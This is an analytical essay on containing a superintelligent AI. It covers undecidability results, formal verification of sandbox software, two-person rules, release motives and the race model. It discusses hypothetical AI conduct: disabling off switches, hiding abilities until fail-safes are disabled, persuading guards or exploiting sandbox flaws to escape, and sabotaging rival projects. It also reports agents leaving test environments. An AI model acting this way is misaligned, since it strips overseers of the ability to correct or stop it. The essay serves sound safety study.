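| Free text | Explanations, designs and plans | Persuade people, or hide a trap in a design |
| Use of tools and networks | Finished work | Act directly on the world |

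The trade-off for an AI that may be hostile can be stated mathematically. If people act only on outputs from a permitted set, the best output in the set determines the best result they can get, and the worst output determines the worst result. Adding outputs can never make the best result worse or the worst result better.

Suppose chemists list eight drugs they would be willing to test and ask the AI to choose one. The most harm it can do through its answer is to pick the worst of the eight. But this guarantee weakens when people ask repeatedly. Twenty such choices have 8²⁰ possible outcomes, more than a billion billion, and chemists who have approved each drug separately have not reviewed all those combinations.

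Checking answers makes the trade-off less severe. Some answers are hard to find but easy to verify, such as the factors of a large number. If people reject every answer that fails the check, they rule out some bad answers without losing the good ones. How much this helps depends on which properties a machine can check.

### The halting problem

Alfonseca and fellow computer scientists looked for a mathematical limit on such checking. They assumed a best case, in which somebody has already written perfectly reliable control rules in a precise programming language, and asked whether a procedure could then guarantee that a superintelligence harms nobody. Their answer relies on a result from the 1930s about the much simpler question of whether a program will ever finish.

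A program that adds two numbers halts, or finishes, almost at once, while a program that keeps adding 1 forever never halts. It is harder to tell whether a program will halt if it goes through the even numbers above two, tests whether each is the sum of two primes, and stops at the first one that isn't. It halts only if such a number exists. If it does halt, running it for long enough will show that, but if it is still running after a year, it might stop the next day or never.

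Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently that no general procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt. The proof assumes that such a procedure exists and derives a contradiction. Call the procedure Halts. It takes a program and an input and always correctly answers yes or no. A programmer could then write another program, Contrary, which takes the code of any program and uses Halts to determine whether that program would halt when given its own code. Contrary runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no.

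When Contrary is given its own code as input, it runs forever if Halts answers that it will halt, and stops if Halts answers that it won't. Halts is wrong in both cases, so no such procedure can exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable when no procedure can correctly answer every instance of it in finite time.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues turned the halting problem into a problem about safety. They used three functions:

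- Harm(R, D) takes a program R and its input D, and returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE if it would not.
- Control(R, D) calls Harm(R, D). It blocks the program if the result is TRUE and lets it run if the result is FALSE.
- HaltHarm(T, I) runs a program T on an input I. If T finishes, HaltHarm then calls HarmHumans(), an operation that harms people and takes finite time.

T runs isolated from the outside world, so it cannot hurt anyone by itself. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise never reaches the harmful step.

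Suppose that Harm gave the right answer for every program and input. Running Harm on HaltHarm, with T and I as HaltHarm's input, would then return TRUE if T halts on I and FALSE if it does not. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So no procedure can correctly compute Harm in every case, and Control, which depends on Harm, cannot exist either.

This covers all possible programs, but the people containing a superintelligence have one particular program. To apply it to that program, Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligence could simulate any program, receive input as complex as the state of the world, and carry out some operation that harms humans. They concluded from this that the containment problem is incomputable.

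They added that people may be unable to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. They cited Rice's theorem in support, a 1953 result that extends undecidability from halting to every non-trivial property of what a program computes. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

The paper attracted wide press attention after it appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in January 2021. Alfonseca and colleagues had changed "such containment" to "total containment" in the abstract. The new wording is more accurate because the theorem concerns a guarantee that is never wrong in either direction.

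### What the theorem leaves open

A guard who blocks every program never lets a harmful one run. This does not contradict the theorem, because Alfonseca and colleagues define a machine as containable only if the control strategy stops it when harm is predicted and *allows it otherwise*. A guard who always refuses does not meet that definition, because he also blocks harmless programs.

A less extreme checker could let a program run only when it had a proof of safety, and block everything else after a fixed time. It too would never let a harmful program run, but by the theorem it would have to block some harmless ones. There would be infinitely many of these, since a programmer could handle a finite number with a list of exceptions. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves that no algorithm can certify the safety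 of a highly expressive AI infallibly, completely and tractably at once. Keepers who care most about safety can give up completeness, though they would lose some benefits.

The construction also assumes a working box. HaltHarm is harmless until T finishes because T cannot reach the outside world. The program can do harm only by calling HarmHumans(), which the programmer has deliberately made available. The theorem therefore concerns whether a checker can predict what a program with dangerous powers will do. It does not prove that a program without such powers can acquire them, which a real AI would need to do to break out.

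A few weeks after the journal version, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which distinguishes arbitrary programs from particular ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable.

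CSER also questioned Alfonseca and colleagues' assumption that a superintelligence could simulate any program. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people choose what to work on for reasons, and an AI could be engineered not to run arbitrary code. An AI that can perform a dangerous operation also need not use it. A program could simulate any other program on request yet always refuse to pass on a call to HarmHumans(). That program would meet the assumption, and an engineer could prove it harmless. CSER still called the unintended consequences of complex programs a great potential source of risk, and it did not conclude that superintelligence would be easy to predict.

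In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), Matthew Fox, a physicist at the University of Colorado, criticised the use of Rice's theorem. The theorem applies to the outputs a program gives for its inputs, but some traits, such as the number of states a machine has, depend on how the program works and can be easily checked. Fox suspects that intelligence depends partly on speed, since a chatbot that took a year to answer would seem less intelligent than one that answered at once. If so, Rice's theorem does not settle whether intelligence is decidable. The argument from HaltHarm does not need Rice's theorem, so this criticism does not affect it.

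The result is also limited because undecidability requires unbounded time and memory, which no real computer has. To illustrate how hard prediction can be, Alfonseca and colleagues cited a six-state machine that runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before it halts. Harm that came after so many steps would endanger no one, because a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 10³⁶⁵¹⁶ seconds to get there, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

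A larger computer could in principle check every possible case for a finite computer. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that this is impractical because a machine with M bits of memory has 2ᴹ possible states. For one kilobyte of memory, that number has 2,467 digits. The obstacle for real machines is therefore the size of the calculation. An AI's keepers would also have to predict how the outside world would react to it.

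Melo and colleagues recommend building AI from parts with proven properties and ensuring that it always halts. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each input, so it always halts. A filter can then examine each output and replace an unacceptable one with a harmless dummy answer. Running the network in a loop, as developers do when they build agents, can remove that guarantee, but a limit on the number of steps restores it. Melo and colleagues think the main practical difficulty is writing a rule that lets the filter correctly tell acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones.

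Alfonseca and colleagues conceded that their theorem does not settle the practical question. They noted that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety, and are confident for all practical purposes that these are not among the troublesome cases. They thought it was not obvious that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, and they did not think computability theory could decide whether it would be.

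### Proofs about particular programs

Alfonseca and colleagues discussed formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets a stated requirement, as one way around undecidability. They wrote that the available techniques worked only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those for train scheduling. They considered the techniques unusable on the scale of a superintelligence.

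AI has since made verification practical for much more software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude, in a project with the verification firm Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs reuse. Claude's proofs came to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Verifying one small operating system core, seL4, had taken 20 person-years.

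According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover only 239 specified entry points, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. Within those limits, the programs finish normally without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed internal check.

Even so, the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. No computer could try them all, but a proof can cover them all at once. The results therefore show that a huge number of cases doesn't always prevent a proof about a particular program. They don't contradict the theorem, since Claude did not produce a procedure that works for every program. They also don't show that anyone could prove a large AI model harmless, which is a far more demanding property than not crashing.

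The results matter more for the software that confines the AI than for the AI itself. Keepers can choose that software, keep it small and prove things about it, even if they can prove very little about the AI. Attackers often take over programs through memory-safety errors, so ruling these out would close a common escape route. Flaws in the physical chip, wrong settings and people with passwords would remain as risks. Anthropic says this work is urgent because AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software.

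The AI writing the proofs might be the one that wants to escape. In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann explains that this need not make the proofs untrustworthy. It doesn't matter if a model produces nonsense, he observes, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof. The checker is a small program that people have verified, and unlike a human guard, it has no psychology for an AI to exploit.

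People still have to decide what the AI should prove. Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus of Runtime Verification, which has a commercial interest in the subject, warn in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that a checked proof covers only its own model of the program and statement of the requirement. An AI that could not fool the checker might still persuade its keepers to accept a requirement that left out the property they needed.

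Some properties are also hard to state at all. Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that a property has to be stated before it can be verified. Programmers can define a memory-safety error exactly, but there is no agreed definition of harm to humans that a computer could apply. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed in their best case that such a definition existed.

### Whether argument alone can settle it

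Nobody has shown by argument alone that a sufficiently capable AI would eventually escape. Suppose its keepers run it without a network connection, read only a proof checker's verdict on each of its proofs, and destroy the machine after a month. Chalmers's argument implies that the verdicts will affect the keepers, but one-word verdicts may not be enough to change their plan. The theorem implies that they cannot predict the behaviour of every program, but they can destroy this one without doing so. The AI might still get out through a flaw in the hardware or because a keeper loses their nerve. How likely that is depends on facts about machines and people that neither the argument nor the theorem supplies.

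The arguments do show that restraint means giving up some benefits. Keepers who want help from a confined AI have to let it influence them, and if they insist on a checker that never passes a harmful program, they will have to reject some harmless ones. Refusing the AI's help also becomes harder as that help becomes more valuable.

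## The case that people would simply not release it, 2014 to 2026

Most people who reject the escape claim do so because they trust humans to have the sense not to build a dangerous superintelligence, or to keep it confined or turn it off. This reply became common after 2014, when Bostrom's book appeared and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking publicly warned about AI. Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, answered Musk and Hawking by asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" and whether people wouldn't then turn the computers off. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, quotes Schmidt with approval in *Apocalypse A.I.* (2017) and adds that AI has developed slowly enough to leave "plenty of time to build in fail-safe systems".

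Digital Trends reported in 2023 that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, had told the BBC that people could switch off the data centre where an advanced AI ran. If an AI was known to be unsafe, he said, "you just don't build it".

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker gave the fullest version of this argument. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (Pinker, 2019), he wrote that an AI that sought power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" unless humans cooperated with it. It would need faster processors, infrastructure and robots, and it could get them only if people worked to hand over control. He conceded that one can always imagine a malevolent, tamperproof computer with power over everything, and his advice was "Don't build one."

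These writers often run together three claims that need separate evidence:

- **Intelligence does not bring persuasion.** A machine could be brilliant and still fail to talk anyone into anything.
- **A forewarned person can always say no.** Even a superb persuader fails against someone who has decided in advance to refuse.
- **Institutions act prudently.** Companies and governments will not build, connect or release a machine that they have good reason to fear.

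The AI stays contained only if the company's board doesn't order its release and the guard doesn't give in.

### Hawking's cat

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski argued in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) that intelligence does not necessarily bring power. He asked how Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, would get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could study the cat's behaviour and think up ways to persuade it, but he could not make it go in. Cegłowski said that a new AI would have no body, so it too would have to rely on persuasion. He thought a large enough gap in intelligence might even make persuasion harder, since people cannot think like cats.

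His next example was Einstein, who could use his arms but would have to rely on force, which has little to do with intelligence. Groups do not always do better. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to kill large numbers of emus, but the emus scattered and the soldiers failed.

The examples show that a cleverer creature can fail at a particular task, but they are a poor guide to an AI and its guard. Hawking and the cat had no common language, whereas a language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and its guard can understand an offer, a threat or a plea. The guard also wants something from the machine. Hawking could have asked somebody else to pick up the cat, and an AI that fails to persuade one person may be able to ask another. By 2026 AI systems were out-persuading expert humans in text conversations, so it is no longer safe to assume that a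 clever machine will be unpersuasive.

Richard Hanania, a political writer, made a more general argument in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* (Hanania, 2023), while warning that he was a novice on AI and had little confidence in what he wrote. He argued that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, because some problems, such as multiplying five by five, are too easy to require much of it, and others are so hard that it barely helps. He doubted that someone with an IQ of 160 would have better ideas than someone with an IQ of 120 about how the United States could bring democracy to China. His extreme example of a hard problem was making Xi Jinping resign and dream of playing American football for the Kansas City Chiefs.

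Hanania thought taking over the world was a very hard problem, because the number of relationships in a society grows much faster than the number of people. Three people at a party form three pairs, and six people form 15. An AI could not practise on a simulation as it does with chess, because it could check the simulation only against a world it does not yet control.

However, escape is a much smaller task than world domination. Hanania himself wrote that manipulating a few engineers would not guarantee that an AI could take over a state, but it may be enough for an AI to escape. Persuading a guard to open a door may fall between the tasks that are too easy and those that are too hard for extra ability to make a difference.

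After several critics pointed out that an AI would not need to understand human society to destroy it, for example with an engineered virus, Hanania wrote in a follow-up that his use of complexity theory now seemed wrong to him. He preferred an argument that Pinker had made in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Pinker had said that making scientists think a thousand times faster would not make science a thousand times faster, because laboratories and clinical trials would still produce data at the same rate.

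This is a good reply to anyone who thinks speed alone makes an AI all-powerful. Like Vinge's example of the fast prisoner, it covers persuasion but not a search for flaws in the box's software.

### Saying no to a good argument

Cegłowski said he had learned that he was "an incredibly persuadable person." He recalled driving home at night through the forests of Vermont, listening to a radio show about conspiracies, and pulling over under a streetlight because he was convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him.

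His remedy was to stop judging some arguments on their merits. He imagined visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years and that everyone must prepare. Someone who debates them for an hour, taking what he called the inside view, may end up convinced. He recommended the outside view instead, which means noticing the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison, and shutting the door even if their case seems irrefutable.

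Cegłowski meant his method for dealing with people who worry about superintelligence, but it would suit an AI's guard at least as well. The guard knows beforehand that the AI wants to get out and may be extremely persuasive. He should therefore expect a dangerous AI to make a brilliant argument for its release, and he has good reason to give that argument little weight. Guards in the AI-box games seem to have done better when they followed something like this rule.

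A guard who follows this rule will also ignore true arguments, including a report of a real fire in the building or a real cure. A householder loses nothing by turning away a cult, but the keepers of an AI pay to run it because they want to use what it tells them. They can act on some of its answers and still refuse every request for release, as long as they can recognise such a request. They may not recognise one if the AI asks for a software update, a faster connection or a new assistant.

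Cegłowski's talk also contains an argument that counts against confinement. He doubted that anybody could program reliable ethics into a machine because "We can't even build a secure webcam." If so, people can't count on building a secure box either, and a guard's refusal to release an AI won't stop it from leaving through a software flaw.

### The culture of safety

Pinker relied less on individuals and more on the norms and institutions that people use to control technology. He thought predictions of disaster ignore these. Rich societies once tolerated large numbers of deaths from accidents in factories, homes and vehicles. Engineers and governments then used accident statistics to improve designs and write regulations, and death rates from these accidents fell by more than 95 per cent from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He found it absurd that engineers with this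 tradition would suddenly give untested machines control of the physical world.

LeCun made a similar comparison with aircraft in an interview published as *Yann LeCun* (TIME, 2023). He said nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet and flown a thousand people in it without a test. It took decades of careful engineering to make airliners very safe, and he expected the same of AI. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died during those decades of trial and error.

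According to their note, the main weakness of the comparison is that societies learned safety from accidents that left nearly everybody alive, whereas a full escape by a superintelligence might leave no chance to fix the design. Societies could still learn about confinement from small breakouts, provided that these come first and people respond to them.

Pinker also wrote that democratic governments have long had the means to put internet-connected cameras in every bar and bedroom, but that they lack the will and their citizens would not stand for it. Nuclear power is a better example of restraint, because it is useful and profitable. Pinker regards the retreat from it as an irrational overreaction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who disagrees with him about AI, puts the yearly growth in nuclear capacity from 1991 to 2010 at about a tenth of what it was just before the Chernobyl disaster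 of 1986. Whether or not the retreat was wise, it shows that frightened societies can turn down a valuable technology.

But they did so after a disaster, and some countries did not follow. France still gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors. Countries such as Italy could close their own plants whatever France did, but an AI that escapes from a laboratory in one country can reach computers in all the others, so a single exception matters far more.

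Russell answered Pinker in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (Russell, 2019). He argued that a safety culture works by having people point out how a design could fail and find ways to prevent it, and that Pinker was citing the existence of this culture as a reason not to do that work. Russell added that the same advanced societies had produced Chernobyl, Fukushima and global warming.

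The two men debated each other the next year in a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat* (2020). Pinker said engineers ought to "test the living daylights" out of any system before giving it control over anything. He thought the AIs in the usual disaster stories, which pursue one goal regardless of everything else, were so unintelligent that "no one will actually empower them".

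Russell doubted that tests could give enough assurance. He pointed out that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed a flaw that made some of its arithmetic wrong. Testing a superhuman AI would be much harder, because testers would have to foresee all the ways it could use the outside world, and because an AI with a motive to escape would try to pass the tests.

Pinker granted that he had "perhaps" overestimated the common sense of AI researchers, but still thought the disaster stories were far from any reasonable engineering concern. Russell did not think it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either learn to make AI safe or put very strong restrictions on its development. Both men expected restraint, but Russell thought it would come only if people took the danger seriously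 beforehand.

LeCun remained confident after several AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026. He had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed the escapes on leaky sandboxes, the restricted environments in which software is run (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). In Seoul that October, he said that current AI was not smart enough to control humanity and that progress was too gradual for an all-powerful machine to appear suddenly. He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets (Park Ji-eun, 2026, iNews24, a Korean news site).

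If insecure sandboxes were the cause, better engineering may fix the problem. But refusing to release an AI is not enough to contain it if it can leave its sandbox without anyone's permission.

### What the off switch can do

Shermer also quoted the roboticist Alan Winfield, who said in 2014 that the danger depended on a series of conditions. People would have to build an AI equal to a human. The AI would have to fully understand how it works, make itself superintelligent and start consuming resources, and people would have to fail to pull the plug. Winfield called the outcome improbable, though not impossible. If each of the five steps has a 50 per cent chance, given the steps before it, the probability of all five is about 3 per cent. At 90 per cent for each step, it is 59 per cent. Once both sides grant a superintelligence with a motive to escape, most of these conditions are already met,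 and the main remaining question is whether people would pull the plug.

In response to Shermer's point about pulling the plug, one reader asked whether a superintelligence could work out how to turn off the fail-safes, and another suggested that it might hide its abilities until it had done so. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, disputed Shermer's belief that people would have time to see superintelligence coming, arguing that an intelligence explosion would break with past rates of progress.

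Russell wrote that "we can always just switch it off" was perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. He thought this response failed because a superintelligent machine would have thought of the switch and taken steps to protect itself. He wrote that people could no more rely on the switch than beat the Go program AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares".

Stuart Russell gave a small mathematical example in an online exchange with LeCun and others, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off first, with probability ε, and the robot has a button that would disable the human. If the coffee is worth 1, the robot's expected reward is 1 − ε if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. It therefore presses the button however small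 ε is, even though it has no hatred or survival instinct.

The neuroscientist Tony Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. If pressing the button has an expected loss of c, the robot presses it only when c is less than ε. LeCun replied that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build such a machine without safeguards in its objective.

Russell's example explains why a machine might want to disable its off switch, which both sides of the escape dispute already grant. It does not show that the machine could, because it assumes the robot has the ability to do so. Boxing an AI is an attempt to take away that ability. The comparison with AlphaGo also assumes the ability to act, since AlphaGo gets as many turns as its opponent. A chess master with only a king left may foresee checkmate but be unable to prevent it.

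Foresight helps the machine choose when to act. Schmidt assumed that people would notice the danger and then turn the machine off, but in Bostrom's treacherous turn, the machine would turn against people only once the off switch no longer worked. To be safe, its operators may have to turn it off while it is still behaving well and earning money.

LeCun and Russell disagreed about a real case, Facebook. LeCun said the company had shown that people can correct a machine's objective, because it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell answered that Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. He thought the system still served the company's profits, and that "we cannot switch it off" for that reason. People kept technical control of the system, since Facebook did change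 it, but the change came after the harm, and nobody considered doing without the system.

### Doors that no guard can open alone

Ordinary security practice supports the claim that people would simply not release the AI better than any appeal to common sense does. Banks and armies assume that somebody will eventually take a bribe, give in to a threat or believe a lie, and they arrange the work so that one such failure is not enough to cause a breach.

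A two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together. To launch an American Minuteman missile, two officers had to turn keys at the same moment, and the keys were too far apart for one person to reach both. Separation of duties gives different steps to different people, so the clerk who approves an invoice cannot also send the payment. A time-delay lock imposes a waiting period, keeping a bank safe shut for some minutes even after the manager enters the right code. Many prisons keep the keys to the outer gate away from officers who work among the inmates.

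Each practice would weaken a different part of the case for escape:

| Practice | What it makes harder for the AI | What the AI could still try |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | Getting out by winning over one guard | An argument that works on both |
| Separation of duties | Getting one person to request, check and carry out a release | Splitting the release into steps that each look harmless |
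| Waiting period | Exploiting a guard's passing mood, and making many attempts | Making delay look costly, or trying again |
| Guard without a key | Talking to anyone who can open the door | Sending its case through the guard |

These practices mainly guard against the AI persuading someone to release it. They don't affect its motive or ability, and they do little to stop it from escaping through a software flaw. Persuasion is the only route the AI-box games tested, and the games excluded most of these practices.

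A second guard adds less protection if both guards would fail for the same reasons. Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of persuading any one guard. If the guards fail independently, it has a 1 per cent chance of persuading both. But suppose that in one case out of 20 the AI has an argument that would persuade anybody, which accounts for half of each guard's 10 per cent. The chance of persuading both is then about 5.3 per cent, and a third guard only reduces it to 5.0 per cent. Guards with different training, employers and sources of information therefore add more protection than additional guards of the same kind. It also helps if some guards do not hear the AI's own version of events.

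Waiting periods limit the number of attempts, which can delay the AI's release for a long time but not indefinitely. If each request for release has a one in a thousand chance of success and the rules allow one request a week, the AI has about a 5 per cent chance of getting out within a year. Over 20 years the chance rises to about 65 per cent, assuming that the guards learn nothing and the AI does not improve.

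Software companies already use some of these controls. One of Hanania's readers quoted a friend as saying that an AI could not get out of the box if a human always released the code and it was rigorously tested every time. Hanania was unconvinced, because understanding present technology is not enough to know what a superintelligence could do. The friend's rule would certainly make escape harder, but the person who approves the code has to understand it well enough to know what to reject, and that becomes more difficult as the AI writes more of it.

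These practices also serve whatever policy the institution has. A two-person rule stops a rogue officer from launching a missile, but it does not stop a president from ordering two obedient officers to launch one. In an AI company, the rule can prevent a release that the leaders do not want, but if they want to release the AI, they only need a second person to approve it.

### Everyone, for as long as the danger lasts

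A guard can easily refuse to release a dangerous AI for one evening, and a company can easily delay a launch. It is much harder for everyone who could release the AI to keep refusing for as long as it is dangerous.

In the 2019 exchange, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, asked how anyone could guarantee that "no single human will act stupidly" and unleash a dangerous AI, even if there were ways to make AI safe. He thought greed for power was a more likely reason than stupidity. Another participant, Richard Mallah, said there were strong pressures to make money from AI before it was safe enough.

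LeCun answered that societies have long used laws to restrain companies and governments, but admitted that this occasionally fails with the most powerful ones. He also proposed building specialised AIs to police the others, and expected a specialised AI to beat a general one with similar computing resources. The policing AIs would be a second line of defence if somebody did release a dangerous AI, which is a different argument from saying that nobody would. The proposal also requires people to trust and empower the policing AIs.

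Pinker's "Don't build one" is sound advice to a single builder, but it doesn't explain why every builder would follow it. Russell told him that people were already investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI. Competition also gives each developer a reason to go ahead if it expects the others to.

Confining an AI also creates pressure to release it, because a box is useful only if something may one day leave it, as Yudkowsky's opponents in 2002 took for granted. The AI's keepers could not be sure what they had confined, so they would need a test for safe release that a dangerous AI could not pass. Until they had one, they would keep paying for a machine they could not fully use.

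The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson dismissed the danger in 2023 but called for a ban on superintelligence in 2026. He did not turn against AI in general. In September 2026 he said that people shouldn't pull the plug on AI just because there was a chance of robots killing everyone, because the technology could still improve lives in many ways, according to TMZ's *Neil deGrasse Tyson Says Not All A.I. Is Bad* (2026).

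In calling for a ban, Tyson still assumes that people can refuse superintelligence, but he no longer leaves that decision to each developer's good sense. His change of mind is not evidence that a superintelligence would escape. If the ban covers superintelligence but not other AI, somebody has to draw the line between them, a difficulty Drexler raised in 1986.

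## Why institutions might release an AI anyway: competition and the number of deciders, 2013 to 2019

Security rules for guards do not help if the organisation itself wants to release its AI. Between 2013 and 2019, researchers listed the motives an organisation might have and built two mathematical models of how several organisations would choose. In both models, people release a dangerous AI even though it has not persuaded anyone to do so.

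### Motives for letting an AI out

The researcher Kaj Sotala argued in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, a 2016 series of blog posts, that AI could cause catastrophe by several separate routes, so blocking one leaves the others open. A cautious group that confines its AI does little good if another group later frees an AI on purpose. Sotala was answering critics who thought a catastrophe required every event in a chain to occur.

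Sotala gave four motives for releasing an AI: profit or competition, ethical conviction, confidence that the AI is safe, and desperation. He added crime and terrorism in a longer version, the book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018). The chapter divides confinement into the technical challenge of building a box the AI can't escape and the social challenge of keeping the people in charge willing to use it.

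Profit is the most ordinary motive, since a firm that involves a person in every decision may lose to one that doesn't. Large companies should be careful because they have a lot to lose from a malfunction, but their caution gives start-ups a chance to overtake them by taking the risk. Sotala cited the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software fault. Other firms continued to trust software with enormous sums.

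Armed forces have similar reasons to reduce human control. A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link that an enemy can jam, and air combat already pushes the limits of human reaction time. Some missile defence systems give their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

Sotala drew on the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki to explain the criminal motive. Under American law, a person can set up a company, name an AI as its manager and leave. If the AI later commits crimes to increase the company's profits, prosecutors may be able to charge its creator with recklessness at most. Terrorists could use such a company to plan an attack while risking only the money they put into it. Sotala thought that most terrorist groups would stop short of destroying the world, but that a few might want to.

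The other motives are more personal. A designer might come to see the AI as a child who deserves freedom. A dying person, or a government losing a war, might release a dangerous AI because a small chance of rescue is better than near-certain death. Researchers might also believe their AI is too weak to do harm, or that it shares human values.

Of these motives, only the last, confidence, requires a mistake about the AI, and even that can be an honest mistake. A dying billionaire who thinks the AI has a 5 per cent chance of finding a cure may be right. A company may know that release is risky and still prefer the risk to losing its market, and a terrorist may want the harm. A guard who can't be fooled gives no protection against these people, and an AI that wants to get out could look for them and encourage them.

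Sotala did not estimate how likely each motive is to lead to a release. Competition between developers deserves the most attention because they already have a sufficiently capable AI, while criminals, terrorists and dying billionaires must first get hold of one.

An AI can also gain power without anyone releasing it. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala's summary of the chapter, describes a company whose AI officially only gives advice. The advice has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. Sotala imagined Google following such an adviser until it dominated the world, while code written by the AI quietly sabotaged other companies' AI projects.

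The employees in this story may defer to the AI even if they doubt it, because each knows that whoever overrules it will be blamed if the decision turns out badly. Sotala cited real cases in which officials doubted a computer model's scores, and could even point to likely errors, but deferred to the model unless they could prove it wrong. Some of those scores led to teachers being fired and to longer prison sentences. Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy had also warned in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015) that AI systems would become harder to replace as people came to rely on them.

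### A race in which caution costs speed

Vinge had argued in 1993 that competition would favour the less restricted machine. Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute turned a similar idea into a mathematical model twenty years later (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*). In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The precautions could include keeping the AI in a box until the team has tested it. The model has these parts:

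- There are n teams.
- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. When µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, and only its AI matters.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
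- A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. The number e, called enmity, runs from 0 to 1. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They solved the model for three cases that differ in how much the teams know.

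In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all of them choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/µ. But it is also ε more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which costs it ε/n. At the equilibrium, the gain equals the cost:

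s = µ/(en)

If µ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the risk is 50 per cent. Five teams choose one fifth, and the risk is 80 per cent. Each of the five has only a one in five chance of winning, so its shortcuts are less likely to cause the disaster, but they improve its chance of winning just as much as they would with two teams.

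In the second case, each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others'. It then chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take greater risks.

In the third case, everyone knows everyone's capability. The strongest team always wins, and its safety level, s, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team could win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level at which overtaking isn't worthwhile, which is Δ/e or 1, whichever is smaller. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70 per cent risk of disaster, because the second team would overtake it if it were any more careful.

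The formulas give the following risks of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity between them, and more information about where each team stands all increase the risk. The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a particular reason to take risks that it would not have if it knew nothing.

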